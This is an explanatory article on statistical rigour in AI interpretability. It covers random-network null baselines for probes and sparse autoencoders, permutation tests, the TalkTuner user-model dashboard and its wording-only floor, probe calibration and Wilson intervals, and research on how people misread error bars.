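The analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the software tests each one separately. If a test gives a false alarm once in 1,000 tries, 50,000 tests will give about 50 false alarms, whether the subject is a person or a dead fish. The remedy is a stricter significance threshold as the number of tests grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

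*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026), a position paper, argues that interpretability research has the same weakness. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the mechanism. To demonstrate this, the researchers gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to an untrained BERT model with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens.

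They then reduced the activations at each layer to principal components, the directions along which the sentences vary most, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to pass, and one in twenty components unrelated to sentiment will pass by chance. If the analysis covered 50 components in each of BERT's 12 layers, we would expect about 30 apparent "sentiment components" by chance. The researchers left out the correction for multiple comparisons to reproduce the salmon study's mistake, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant with it.

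They also trained a simple probe on each layer, and it predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set better than chance. This kind of result can persist with more data. As with "ibuprofen" in the medicine example, a probe can pick out a word such as "terrible" even in a random network. The probe has then found real information about the words, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to recognise a bad review.

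### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, and the medicine probe can illustrate most of them.

*Estimation error* comes from limited data and arbitrary choices, such as which 2,000 prompts the makers collected. If they had tried hundreds of probes and reported only the best one, its reported accuracy would be too high. Larger samples, intervals and corrections for multiple comparisons all help.

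*Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. The medicine probe separates prompts with one flat boundary. Suppose questions about drugs lay in one region of activation space and questions about surgery in another, with all other prompts in between. No flat boundary could separate medical from non-medical prompts, and the probe would do poorly even though the activations contained the information. Reporting how much the best explanation leaves unexplained would reveal the problem.

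A *mismatch* between what researchers measure and what they claim is harder to notice because the measurement may be sound. For instance, the BERT probe's accuracy shows that sentiment can be decoded, but it doesn't show that BERT computes it.

*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The paper treats this as the deepest of the four problems, because more data of the same kind cannot solve it. Its smallest example is a network with one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either is 1. The output is still correct if we switch off $B$, so $A$ seems to explain it, but switching off $A$ instead gives the same evidence for $B$. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't help, since $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

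We can settle the question with another experiment, setting $X$ to 0 and forcing $A$ to 1. The network outputs 1, but the $B$-only explanation predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing $B$ to 1 instead rules out the $A$-only explanation in the same way, which leaves the one that includes both units. We know which units to force in this toy network, but in a large model, backup routes may operate only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal them. The paper therefore advises researchers to report every explanation they have not ruled out, for instance "either unit is enough", instead of picking one. Circuits extracted from language models have the same problem. A comparison with random networks can expose chance findings and exaggerated claims, but it cannot determine whether to choose $A$ or $B$.

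### Feature labels for a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the trained models and several random versions. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. A third used Pythia's published weights from before the first training step. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so that no token had a consistent representation.

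Llama-3.1-70B wrote explanations for 100 features sampled from each SAE. To score each explanation, the same model read passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature had been active on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in smaller models, where the random versions scored relatively low.

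These scores resemble the ones on Neuronpedia's feature pages, although Neuronpedia usually uses a different method. A site could probably build equally convincing pages for a random network, with consistent top examples, a sensible label and a respectable score. The score would be correct, because the label would predict where the feature is active, but it would not show that the model had learned anything.

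Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random models it stayed low, so a typical feature responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to explain and score, and it can exist in an untrained model. Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores miss how abstract a feature is, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. Their paper's original title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, emphasized SAEs, whereas the current one is about the metrics.

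Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that did find differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanation scores distinguished trained from random transformers, but their transformers had only one layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because rare concepts often come with rare words, so even untrained activations reflect them, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A null baseline for one kind of model and data may therefore not apply to another.

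Some researchers think the scoring procedure explains part of the result. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, several people in the field accepted the finding but blamed it partly on the automatic pipeline for explanations. This report is second-hand, but it fits Heap and colleagues' view that the metrics are at fault.

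A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), randomised the SAE and left the language model unchanged. It began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so that each dictionary could be checked against the correct one. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong dictionary.

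Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the model Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of them at or near random values. In the mildest version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Explanations of these features had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing.

This comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. Stricter versions did worse. SAEs with completely fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.73 after full training, in a test of targeted edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan but keep French as its language. When the researchers fixed which inputs activate each feature, only about 30% of the explanations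 scored above 0.7. Full training clearly improves an SAE, but a high explanation score is weak evidence that the features are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

Other metrics have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard benchmark suite for SAEs, partly by rescoring the same SAE with new random seeds. He concluded that two of the suite's metrics should not be used and that the rest are noisier than the field had assumed.

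A more promising check is to retrain the dictionary from another random starting point and see whether the feature reappears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from a GPT-2 with random weights could get high explanation scores but did not reappear after retraining. Features from trained models reappear more often, but Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than half of a dictionary's features stay the same, and that the frequent, clear ones are more stable than the rare ones. A feature page could therefore state that a feature appeared in, say, four of five dictionaries. This would help rule out an accident of SAE training, but it would not show that the model uses the feature.

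### Ranking the real result among random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. Suppose the makers of the medicine probe report that it classifies 86% of new prompts correctly. Half of the prompts are medical, so guessing would give 50%. They can test whether the model's training contributed to the result as follows:

1. Choose one measure in advance, here the accuracy on prompts that the probe did not see in training.
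2. Draw $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run the whole procedure again on each one, with the same prompts, layer and settings. This includes fitting a new probe, because the original one would only guess on a random network's activations and would make the baseline look far too low.
4. Count how many random networks do at least as well as the real one, and calculate

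$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network, and $T_b$ is the result for random network $b$. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator to include the trained network's result in the group. If training made no difference, each of the $B + 1$ results would be equally likely to rank first, so the trained network would rank first by chance with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest possible $p$.

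The makers draw 20 random networks, whose probes reach between 68% and 77%. None matches the trained network's 86%, so $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048. If one had reached 86%, $p$ would have been $2/21$, or about 0.095. The trained network's probe scores 36 points above guessing but only 9 above the best random network. Most of the 36 points were therefore available without training the network, presumably because words such as "ibuprofen" reveal the topic.

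The $p$-value depends only on rank, so it would still be $1/21$ if the trained network had scored 78% or 99%. A dashboard should therefore report the gain as well. The gain over the best random network tends to shrink as more random networks are drawn, because the best random score tends to rise. If the random results follow a bell curve centred on 72.5%, the best of 100 would typically be about 78.5%, and the gain would shrink to 7.5 points although the model was the same. The gain over the average, 13.5 points here, does not have this problem. Showing the average and the range of the random results together would be clearest.

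Multiple comparisons can invalidate this test too. Suppose the makers tried ten layers and reported the best. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and they would need at least 199 random networks to reach it. They could instead pick the best of the ten layers for each random network as well, and compare those results with the trained network's best. This treats the choice of layer as part of the procedure and takes only 20 draws.

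The test was run with 100 random networks on three tasks. For film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the later layers showed an upward trend that a larger sample might confirm. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers still did better than those on the random networks.

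The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160m. The researchers randomised the transformer blocks but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38% after they passed through the random blocks. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions, but the paper describes the improvement as slight. A small gain can equal many standard deviations if the random results hardly vary, so readers also need to see the gain in its original units.

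### Choosing what to randomise

Full randomisation is only one possible null baseline, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating which baseline a study used. The main options for a probe differ in what they test and how much computing they need.

| Null baseline | What changes | Question it answers | Cost of each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | All of the model's weights | Did training contribute to the result? | One run of all prompts through a random network, and a new probe |
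| Block reinitialisation | The weights of one or more blocks | Did training these blocks add anything to the information that reaches them? | One run of all prompts, and a new probe |
| Rotation | The axes of the activation space | Does the result depend on particular directions, such as single neurons? | A calculation on stored activations |
| Shuffled labels | Which prompt has which label | Could the probe have done this well by fitting noise? | A new probe on stored activations |

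The results with shuffled labels and with random networks can differ without contradicting each other. With shuffled labels, the medicine probe's accuracy should fall to about 50% on new prompts, which would confirm that the activations contain information about the topic. Accuracy on the fully random networks is 68% to 77%, so much of this information does not come from training.

A badly chosen null baseline can be useless. If the makers rotate the activations and fit a new linear probe, its boundary can rotate with them, so the probe will score 86% every time. All 20 draws then tie with the real result, and $p = 21/21 = 1$, whatever the model has learned. Rotation is better suited to claims about individual neurons, such as Cammarata's figure of 70% for GPT-2 XL. If his AI tools also found one main meaning in 65% of random directions from the same layers, the neurons would hardly differ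 from random directions in this respect.

None of these options requires training another language model, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' test required training image classifiers on shuffled labels. The computing time depends mainly on the interpretability method. A linear probe takes little computing to fit. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about twelve hours on one high-end processor, so SAEs for 20 random networks would take about 240 hours. For SAEs, comparing scores directly with those from a few random networks may be more realistic than running a formal test.

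### Structure from the input, and work that needs no test

Random networks still process their input in a consistent way, and critics can reasonably object that they are not empty. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sums of a few patterns, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists which patterns are present and is mostly zero. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

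$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The patterns now point in new directions, but the same short list $z$ still describes the input. An SAE that recovers these patterns from a random network is finding structure that was already in the input, and Heap and colleagues accept that the SAE may faithfully describe the simple computation such a network performs. They also found signs that random networks can make activations look sparser than the input, and they leave open which effect matters more.

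Whether a null baseline of 77% undermines the medicine probe therefore depends on the claim. A clinic that only wants to send medical questions to a nurse can rely on the 86% if the probe does as well on the clinic's own prompts. It might still ask whether a simple list of medical words would work as well, since even random networks reach 77%. If a dashboard is used to claim that the model has learned to recognise medical questions, the relevant number is the gain over the random networks. A better experiment would use prompts whose topic is not obvious from single words. For example, "How long should I wait between the white ones and the blue ones?" may be about tablets or laundry, depending on the conversation before it.

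Others would judge a method by whether it helps with a practical task and leave the statistics aside. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this practical aim but points out that tests of usefulness can also produce spurious results. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing experiment, for example, random directions score about 0.6, so a score of 0.6 doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right directions.

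Exploratory work has a stronger case for exemption, and the paper exempts it. Someone who browses feature pages for ideas loses little by following a few false leads, as long as a proper experiment comes later, and requiring 20 random networks before anyone may look at a feature would slow this work down for little benefit. But a dashboard's makers cannot control how people use a reading afterwards. A researcher may treat a label as a hypothesis, while a colleague who receives a screenshot of it takes it for a result. For the medicine probe, at least, the makers could avoid this with little work. The null baseline for its accuracy does not depend on what a viewer types, so they can compute it once and show it with every reading until the model or the probe changes.

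## A chatbot dashboard that shows percentages about its user

Unlike the medicine probe, which classifies prompts, TalkTuner classifies the person writing them. Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard presented this prototype, meant for the general public, in 2024. Next to a chat window, it lists the user's likely age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for each category, and it updates the percentages live as the conversation goes on. Unusually for a dashboard of model internals, its users already know the correct answers about themselves.

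The project began in 2023, when the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it switched to feminine forms. According to Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, Viégas and her longtime collaborator Martin Wattenberg then wondered what else a chatbot might infer about its users.

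*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposes that chatbots should have dashboards, as other complicated devices do. It assumes that neural networks contain interpretable models of parts of the world. The network's models of its user and of itself would matter in almost any application, and its model of itself might include whether it is currently producing fiction or fact. An updated version, *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), compares such displays to fuel gauges, oven thermometers and the Tesla screen that shows the road as the car's software has inferred it.

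Viégas and Wattenberg accept that their assumption is controversial, and that a language model might be little more than a haphazard collection of statistics. They answer that a partial model would be enough, because a display needs only a few important dimensions. They also warn against showing everything, since a coding assistant's estimate of a programmer's skill, for example, could be accurate and still insulting. Someone trying to make a chatbot produce harmful text could use the display to see which prompts bring it closer to doing so, but Viégas and Wattenberg expect the benefits to outweigh this risk.

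The thermometer comparison is imperfect because a thermometer's maker can check it against a better thermometer, but no instrument directly measures what a chatbot assumes about its user. Probe makers usually check their probes against the user's real attributes instead. If a chatbot treats a 70-year-old as a teenager, a probe that returns "older adult" passes this check, even though the accurate reading of the chatbot's internal state is "adolescent".

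### How TalkTuner reads and changes the user model

TalkTuner runs on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta. Chen and colleagues needed conversations with known user attributes to train its probes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or status. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) counts 2,900 to 4,500 of these conversations per attribute in the released data.

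The percentages come from *reading probes*. The software adds a prompt about the user to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applies a linear probe to the resulting activation. On held-out conversations, these probes identified the correct category 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute. The percentages therefore describe the model's state after this added prompt, which is not part of the normal conversation.

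To change the model's behaviour, TalkTuner uses separate *control probes*, trained on the activation at the end of the user's own message. When a user selects a category $k$, the software adds that category's direction $w_k$ to the activations while the model writes its reply:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, w_k$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The control probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes, at 91% to 96%, but Chen and colleagues found that they steered the answers better. This is another case where a probe's accuracy poorly predicts its effect on the model. In one demonstration, the chatbot offered direct flights from Boston to Hawaii to a user of high socioeconomic status and told a user of low status that there were none.

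The steering results are stronger evidence for a user model than the percentages are, because they show that shifting activations along the control probes' directions changes the chatbot's answers. But the percentages come from different probes, which read a different position in the text.

### What 19 participants did with the readings

Chen and colleagues tested the prototype with 19 people, who asked it for help with everyday tasks such as planning a trip, choosing an outfit for a party and designing an exercise plan. The participants used the chatbot without a dashboard, with a dashboard that only displayed the readings, and with one that also had controls.

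The readings became more accurate as a conversation grew longer. After six turns they matched the participants' own descriptions in about 78% of cases, well below the 94% to 98% for role-played users. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 76 readings, covering four attributes for each of 19 people. Even if these were all independent, the 95% interval would run from about 67% to 86%. The additional text in each conversation improved the readings. Neither the model nor the probes learned from the participants, although Weaver writes that the system became more accurate as it engaged with more users.

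When a reading was wrong, participants could use the controls to correct it and ask again. They also set false values on purpose to see how the answers changed. Seven of the 19 explicitly said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. Weaver reports that some participants felt validated and others felt surveilled. One said that if the user model was always there, they would rather see and adjust it than have it be invisible.

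If a woman sees "male: 80%", either the chatbot is treating her as a man or the probe has misread the activation, and the display does not show which. Moving the control to "female" and getting a different answer would not tell her either, because adding the direction can change the answer in both cases. An unmodified answer that reveals the assumption, as happened in Portuguese, would be better evidence. Participants who assumed that every wrong percentage meant the chatbot had misjudged them may sometimes have been correcting an error in the probe.

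### How much the wording gives away

Garg tested whether TalkTuner's accuracy requires a language model. He trained a simple classifier on the words, word pairs and short letter sequences in the same role-played conversations, without activations. He calls this classifier's accuracy the *floor*, because a probe's score has to exceed it to be evidence of anything beyond the wording.

| Attribute | Number of categories | TalkTuner's reading probe | Wording only | Wording only, trained on GPT-3.5 users and tested on Llama-2 users |
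|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education | 3 | 0.96 | 0.97 | No Llama-2 data |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The classifier did about as well as the probes on every attribute. It did equally well when given only the user's messages, so the clues are in what the role-played users wrote. Some of these clues are habits of the language model that played the user, since the classifier's accuracy fell when a different model played the user (last column).

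Garg also defines a normalised score, the share of the possible improvement over the floor that a probe achieves. With $R$ for the probe's score, $F$ for the floor and $C$ for the *ceiling*, the best score that the full input allows, it is

$$U = \frac{R - F}{C - F}$$

For gender, with a ceiling of 1, the rounded figures give $U = (0.94 - 0.92)/(1 - 0.92) = 0.25$. The denominator is so small that changing the probe's score by one percentage point changes $U$ by about 0.12, and Garg advises comparing the raw scores here.

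This result doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. A chatbot can only learn about its user from the text, so any user model must rely on clues of this kind. But the role-played conversations made the answer so obvious that the probes had no room to do better than a word count. TalkTuner's 94% to 98% is weak evidence about the model without the word-count score next to it, just as the medicine probe's 86% looked less impressive beside the random networks' results. Probing can give clearer results on other tasks. Garg applied the same test to probes for whether a statement is true. When the test moved from statements about numbers to Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier fell to chance at 49%, while the published probes still reached 97%.

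### Real conversations and later dashboards

At a 2025 workshop on TalkTuner and related tools, participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and proposed using real conversations as well as synthetic ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since shown how much the choice of training data can matter. They trained probes on 15,000 prompts that open with an explicit statement about the user and then give an unrelated task. On similar prompts, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms and weights every category equally. On natural conversations, they scored 0.39 to 0.43, while probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72.

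TalkTuner's role-played users revealed themselves less bluntly than this, so its probes may not lose as much. Holmov and colleagues also judged correctness differently. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and tested whether the probe could predict the model's answers, true or not. This test suits a display of the user model better than a comparison with the user's real attributes would, although the model's answers to direct questions may differ from the assumptions it acts on.

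Their method compresses an activation into 128 numbers that reproduce the model's beliefs when added to a second copy of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with these numbers changed the model's stated belief in 78% of attempts, compared with 21% for the original activations and 13% for a random vector. It also changed other attributes 37% of the time, so a slider labelled "gender" might also change the model's assumptions about education. A user who sees a different answer can't tell which change caused it.

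*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a dashboard for people who design their own chatbots. It covers eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic. For each trait, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it. The software measures how far the activation for a user's instructions points in that direction, then shows the results in a circular chart before any conversation starts.

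In an online study, participants' estimates differed from the activation scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The researchers counted these differences as misjudgements by the participants, which assumes that the scores are correct. The dashboard raised participants' trust in the chatbot but did not change how they revised their designs. If some scores predict the chatbot's behaviour poorly, the participants may have been right about those traits, and their higher trust would be a problem.

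### Why 0.85 is not an 85% chance

TalkTuner's percentages and the medicine panel's 0.85 come from the same kind of calculation. Whether the result can be read as a probability depends on both the direction and the length of the weight vector $w$.

Suppose the makers double $w$ and $b$. The boundary between medical and other prompts stays where it was, so every prompt keeps its classification and the accuracy remains 86%. But the score for the ibuprofen question rises from 1.73 to 3.46, and the panel now shows 0.97. If they halve $w$ and $b$ instead, it shows 0.70. We cannot tell from accuracy alone which of the three numbers best estimates the probability.

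Training does not reliably produce the right length either. An activation in a large model has thousands of dimensions, so with 2,000 training prompts a flat boundary can often separate the two groups perfectly. When it does, longer weights always fit the training data better, because they push every reading closer to 0 or 1. Only a penalty on long weights stops them growing, and the makers choose its strength.

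The usual measure of a probe's calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts the readings into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average reading in each bin with the actual share of positive cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share}_b - \text{reading}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total. An ECE of 0.10 means the readings are off by 10 percentage points on average.

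Recent tests differ widely on how well calibrated probes are. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto trained probes to judge whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct, and found the raw scores severely miscalibrated (*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, 2026). In a small test in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), two probes had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.010 on each of four kinds of text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.044 for a probe that predicts whether a model's forecast will prove correct, less than half that of the confidence the model stated in words. The probe was better calibrated than the stated confidence, but about equally good at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones.

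A probe's makers therefore have to test its calibration, and they need a fairly large sample. Mishra and colleagues had 100 cases per writing style for the final calibration test. Researchers generally call a probe well calibrated if its ECE is below 0.05, but chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated probe an ECE of about 0.10 if its 100 readings were spread evenly over ten bins. A test of this size can detect severe miscalibration but not small differences.

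If a probe is miscalibrated, its makers can correct the readings without retraining it. *Platt scaling* passes the score through another fitted S-shaped curve, and *isotonic regression* uses a fitted series of steps that never go down. Neither method reverses the order in which the probe ranks any two prompts. The makers should fit the correction on one set of labelled prompts and test it on another, because testing it on the same prompts will make it look better than it is.

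### An interval for the readings near 0.85

The makers of the medicine panel test their probe on 400 held-out prompts. Fifty of these get readings between 0.8 and 0.9, averaging 0.85, but only 36 of the 50 are about medicine. That is 72%, 13 percentage points below the average reading.

Fifty prompts are a small sample, so the makers also need an interval. The formula used above for Cammarata's 500 neurons works poorly when the sample is small or the share is close to 0% or 100%. If 10 out of 10 prompts were medical, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if ten prompts had removed all doubt. The *Wilson interval*, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It contains every true rate $p$ that is compatible with the observed share $\hat{p}$, in the sense that

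$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the typical sampling error if $p$ is the true rate, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.72$ and $n = 50$, this is

$$\frac{0.758 \pm 0.130}{1.077} \approx 0.704 \pm 0.121$$

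or about 58% to 83%. The centre is slightly below 72% because the formula pulls small samples towards one half. For 10 out of 10, it gives 72% to 100%.

The average reading of 0.85 lies above the whole interval, so a displayed 0.85 probably overstates the chance that the prompt is medical. A corrected panel could show 72%, with the interval of 58% to 83%. If the makers check ten bins this way and the 95% intervals are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the true rate.

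The probe's overall accuracy has a much narrower interval. It classified 344 of the 400 prompts correctly, which is 86%, with a Wilson interval of about 82% to 89%. This accuracy is the share of prompts whose readings fell on the correct side of 0.5, and it includes many easy prompts with readings near 0 or 1. The 72% applies only to prompts with readings like the one on the screen. A viewer who sees "0.85" next to "accuracy 86% (82–89%)" will naturally but wrongly think that the second number confirms the first.

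### What the interval leaves out

The Wilson interval covers one source of uncertainty, the choice of test prompts. Other sources need their own tests.

| Source | Example for the medicine probe | How to measure it | Does the Wilson interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sample | A different 50 prompts with readings near 0.85 | Wilson interval or resampling | Yes, if the prompts are independent |
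| Training run | A different 2,000 training prompts or random seed | Train the probe again several times | No |
| Choice of layer | Layer 18 in place of layer 20 | Compare layers, then test on new prompts | No |
| Unfamiliar prompts | Questions in Polish | Label and test a sample of such prompts | No |

Even for the test sample, the interval assumes that each prompt adds independent information. If the 50 prompts came from ten people who each asked five similar questions, the interval would be too narrow. Mishra and colleagues had this problem because each exam question appeared in their data with both a correct and a wrong answer. They used a *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the test data with replacement and recalculates the result each time, and they always drew the two versions of a question together. A test of TalkTuner should likewise draw all of a user's data together,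 because one person's four attributes and successive messages are not independent.

How much results vary between training runs depends on what is retrained. Garg trained small transformers of several sizes from five random seeds each and probed them for a hidden quantity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the score was 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the largest size, and 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20 for the smallest, so Garg could have learned very little from one run of the smallest model. In TalkTuner or the medicine panel, the language model is fixed and only the probe would be retrained. A linear probe with a penalty on its weights has a single best solution for a given training set, so a new seed matters mainly if it changes which prompts are in the set. The earlier range of 0.78 to 0.91 for the ibuprofen question reflects this variation, which the interval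 around 72% does not include.

The choice of layer can matter even if it barely affects accuracy. For each model and writing style, Mishra and colleagues reported the layer that did best on the test set, which tends to overstate accuracy. The bootstrap intervals of eight layers typically overlapped the best layer's. Probes with similar overall accuracy can still give different results for the same prompt, and a dashboard that displays only one probe doesn't show those differences.

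The largest errors may come from prompts that differ from the training data. Mishra and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC fell by about 0.03 on other medical specialties and by about 0.10 when textbook questions were rewritten as clinical notes, patient questions or casual messages. It fell by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions, and the difference in question format did not explain the loss. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that probes for a model's chance of answering correctly generalized reasonably well to new data from the same field, but not consistently to a different one, such as from factual questions to mathematics. Calibration can also worsen, as it did for the forecasting probe, whose ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on questions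 from Sky Sports and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera.

A change in how common medical prompts are is enough to spoil the percentage, even if the prompts themselves look the same. Half of the makers' test prompts are medical. Suppose that only 5% of the prompts in everyday use are. The odds for a reading near 0.85 were 36 to 14, or about 2.6 to 1, and the new mix multiplies them by $0.05/0.95$:

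$$\frac{36}{14} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.135, \qquad \frac{0.135}{1 + 0.135} \approx 0.12$$

Only about 12% of the prompts with this reading would now be medical. The original interval would still be 58% to 83%, and testing more prompts from the old mix would only narrow it.

### How people misread error bars

Adding an interval helps only if viewers understand it, and even scientists often do not. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to move one of two averages on a graph until the difference was just statistically significant. Many of the 473 respondents confused 95% confidence intervals with standard error bars, which are only about half as long. A common mistake was to place the bars so that they just touched. For two independent groups of equal precision, touching 95% intervals correspond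 to a $p$-value of about 0.006, and touching standard error bars to about 0.16. People who use this rule will therefore miss real differences with 95% intervals and see differences that aren't there with standard error bars.

Correll and Gleicher (2014) showed crowd workers bar charts of an average with an error bar for its margin of error, and asked them to judge how likely a given value was. Viewers tended to consider values inside the coloured bar more likely than values above it that were equally far from the average. They also treated the error bar as a sharp boundary between plausible and implausible values. Charts that faded out gradually or narrowed away from the average reduced both problems.

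Kerns and Wilmer (2021) later offered a different explanation for the first of these. They asked people to draw individual data points that could have produced a bar showing an average. About one in five drew them all below the top of the bar, as if it showed a total. They attribute the bias largely to a minority who misread the chart completely, rather than to a slight distortion in everybody's judgement. A softer edge might not help that minority, who need to know what the bar represents.

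A more serious confusion for probe readings is between uncertainty about an average and variation among individual cases. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) asked participants how much they would pay to rent a better boulder for an imaginary sliding contest. Some saw 95% confidence intervals for each boulder's average distance, and others saw 95% prediction intervals, which show how much individual slides vary. The underlying results were the same, but participants who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more and overestimated the benefit. More observations narrow a confidence interval without reducing the variation between individual slides.

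The medicine panel could cause the same mistake. If the makers tested 5,000 prompts with readings near 0.85 and found that 3,600 were medical, the interval would narrow to 71–73%. A viewer might take the narrow interval to mean that the panel has almost certainly classified the ibuprofen question correctly, but 28% of the prompts with such readings would still be about something else. Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) found that even medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty made this mistake, and that graphs of individual outcomes reduced it.

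### Animated outcomes and counted dots

Several newer displays replace the interval with individual outcomes. A *hypothetical outcome plot* is an animation in which each frame shows one result drawn at random from the distribution. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) found that people judged how often one quantity would exceed another more accurately with these animations than with error bars or violin plots (shapes that are wider where values are more common). The animations had no such advantage for questions about a single quantity, such as its average. In the boulder experiments, both animations and prediction intervals reduced the overestimation more than rescaling the axis did.

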